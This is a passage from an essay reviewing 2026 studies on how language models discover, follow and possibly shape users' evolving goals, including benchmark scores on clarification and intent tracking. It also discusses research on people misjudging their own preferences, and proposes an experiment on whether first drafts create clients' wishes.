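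The researchers therefore also tested the system with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. With DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the model with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, these percentages are 21, 20 and 18 people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. People who used DiscoverLLM tended to finish sooner. Some felt that it had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

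The simulated users never change their minds, so Kim and colleagues checked whether real people do. They found a genuine reversal in only 4 of the 75 conversations, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. A language model picked out the candidates for checking and may have missed some. The sessions also averaged about 15 minutes, which gave people little time to change their minds. Above all, a lack of reversals doesn't show that people had their goals beforehand, because someone who adopts the system's first suggestion and keeps it never reverses either.

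### Finding a fixed task and following a changing one

Two other tests from 2026 examine how well models keep track of a goal that emerges gradually. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) start with fully specified tasks and have a language model rewrite them as vague requests. A request for a particular toy excavator, for example, becomes "I need something to keep him busy". A simulated user who knows the full task becomes more specific during the conversation. The model being tested can talk for up to 15 turns and decides when to start work. After each turn, the researchers separately ask it to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is right.

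When requests were vaguest, 14 models on average ranked the right task first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 typically started work within two turns. Others asked more questions and still chose the wrong task, so asking too few questions wasn't the only problem.

Dai and colleagues then had 50 people play the assistant for five products, with more specific opening requests. The people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for a typical one. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, their typical score rose to 49.5%. Apparently the models could interpret the answers well enough but had trouble getting useful ones. With so few conversations, the gap between people and the best model could be due to chance,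 but most models did better when they read the people's conversations.

The user's requests evolve in this test, but the true task stays fixed and unspoken. The models did about equally well with simulated users and real people. But the real people described products they had already bought, so the comparison doesn't cover people who are still deciding what they want.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested models in conversations where the user's goal changes. They started with problems that have checkable answers and worked backwards from each to create a conversation that ends with that problem. The simulated user can reveal a detail, revise one (moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn), or switch to a related task (booking a table after finding a restaurant). The main test includes two changes of each kind, and the table compares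 accuracy after all six with accuracy when the model receives the whole problem at once.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% → 80.5% | 98.0% → 82.0% | 96.5% → 78.5% |
| Database queries | 80% → 71% | 75% → 72% | 76% → 53% |
| Web research | 65% → 57% | 51% → 40% | 36% → 15% |
| Software repair | 86% → 80% | 86% → 84% | 76% → 76% |

Switching tasks usually lowered scores the most. On mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 97% after two revised details and 87.5% after two task switches. On database queries with switches, restating all of the user's current requirements at each turn raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the whole problem at once. A designer could do something similar by restating the brief with every new draft, which would also give the client a chance to correct it. Newer models have since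 replaced most of those in both tests, and may do better.

These changes of mind are scripted. The user would have moved the search to Brooklyn whatever the model suggested, so the test measures whether a model can follow a change, not whether it caused one. Dai et al. and Kim et al. also fix the goal before the first reply. This makes scoring possible but rules out constructed goals, as Kim et al. acknowledge. Their simulated users can discover only wishes that are already in the tree.

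### When people misjudge their own preferences

People may also have a consistent preference but describe it wrongly. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people when they would want AI to help them draft an email. The 16 scenarios, written with the help of GPT-5, varied in whether the email was urgent, hard to write, from someone important, and routine or new. Each person compared 15 pairs of scenarios, which gave 750 choices, and then ranked the four factors by importance.

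On average, people ranked urgency first among the factors, but its correlation with how strongly they preferred help in a scenario was about zero, compared with 0.60 for the effort of writing the email. Weighting the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on the choices predicted 61.3%.

The paper calls this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which seems too strong. Effort ranked close behind urgency, averaging 2.18 against 2.06, and the best rule beat the worst by less than four percentage points. The study also concerns when people want a draft, not what they want it to be like. Still, it adds to the evidence from Wilson and colleagues' poster experiment that people's reasons can be a poor guide to their choices.

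Lai and colleagues treat the choices as the real preferences and the rankings as mistakes, but Slovic's review gives a reason for caution. When people's choices between bets contradicted the prices they put on those bets, he didn't assume the choices were right. Similarly, someone who ranks urgency first might, on reflection, want a system that follows the ranking.

### Finding out what someone wants, or deciding it

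If drafts help to shape a wish, a system that writes them has some influence over what people end up wanting. But people also reject drafts, which is the best reason to think the system is still learning something about what they want. The person with the essay rejected a formal version, an emotional one and a distant one. If drafts simply created the wish, the first competent version should have been enough. The later market experiments with bets support this to some extent, since repetition, feedback and penalties made people's choices and prices agree.

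But rejecting some drafts shows only that the person has limits. Many different essays might fall within those limits, and people can recognise only the ones they see. Kim and colleagues found that their models' options often lacked variety. A client who picks one of three similar directions may feel that the choice was entirely their own, but that feeling is weak evidence that it was, as the designers' enthusiasm for separating newspapers suggests. The people in Baumler and colleagues' study likewise didn't seem to notice how much of the language model's style remained in the drafts they had edited.

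With most posters, the client's dispositions probably rule out a great deal, and the drafts settle much of the rest. This is part of what clients pay designers for, and it isn't necessarily bad. Quoting an earlier paper of his, Slovic argues that people who survey the public about the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects", helping people build a view they can defend. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argues that if talking with a doctor about treatment helps to construct a patient's preference, the doctor should take part knowingly and avoid dominating the conversation.

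In DiscoverLLM's simulations, a model can't earn any reward by planting a wish, because the tree is fixed. With real people there is no tree to check against, so a reward based on the number of specific wishes they expressed would credit a model as much for planting a wish as for uncovering one.

An experiment could measure how much the first draft shapes what clients end up wanting. Suppose 200 clients with similar briefs are randomly split into two equal groups, one shown a loud poster first and the other a quiet one. All then go through the same revision process. If 70% of those who started with the loud poster end up wanting a loud one, compared with 30% of the others, then the outcome depended on the first draft for at least 40% of clients. If the final shares are the same in both groups, the first draft probably did not shape many clients' wishes.

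A difference between the groups could also mean that clients stopped too early. Someone who wants a quiet poster without realising it may accept a good loud one because they haven't seen a quiet one. To check this, the researchers could show everyone finished posters of both kinds at the end. Clients who switch probably hadn't yet discovered what they wanted. If clients in both groups stay with the style they started with, that is better evidence that the drafts created the preference, although some may just be reluctant to abandon work they have put effort into.

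Choices from before the project would help show whether a client already had a preference or formed it while reviewing drafts. If their reactions to other people's posters, collected weeks earlier, predict the final choice whichever draft came first, the client probably already had the preference. Asking again a month later is less informative, because a preference formed during the project can last as long as one that existed before it. It would help to ask in different ways, because a preference that stays the same when the client chooses between posters, rates them and says what they would give up for one is less likely to be a product of the question.

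None of the three studies with simulated users made these comparisons, and a designer with one client can't run the experiment. But the designer can start with two very different drafts, keep the rejected ones, and let the client look at them again before the poster goes to print.
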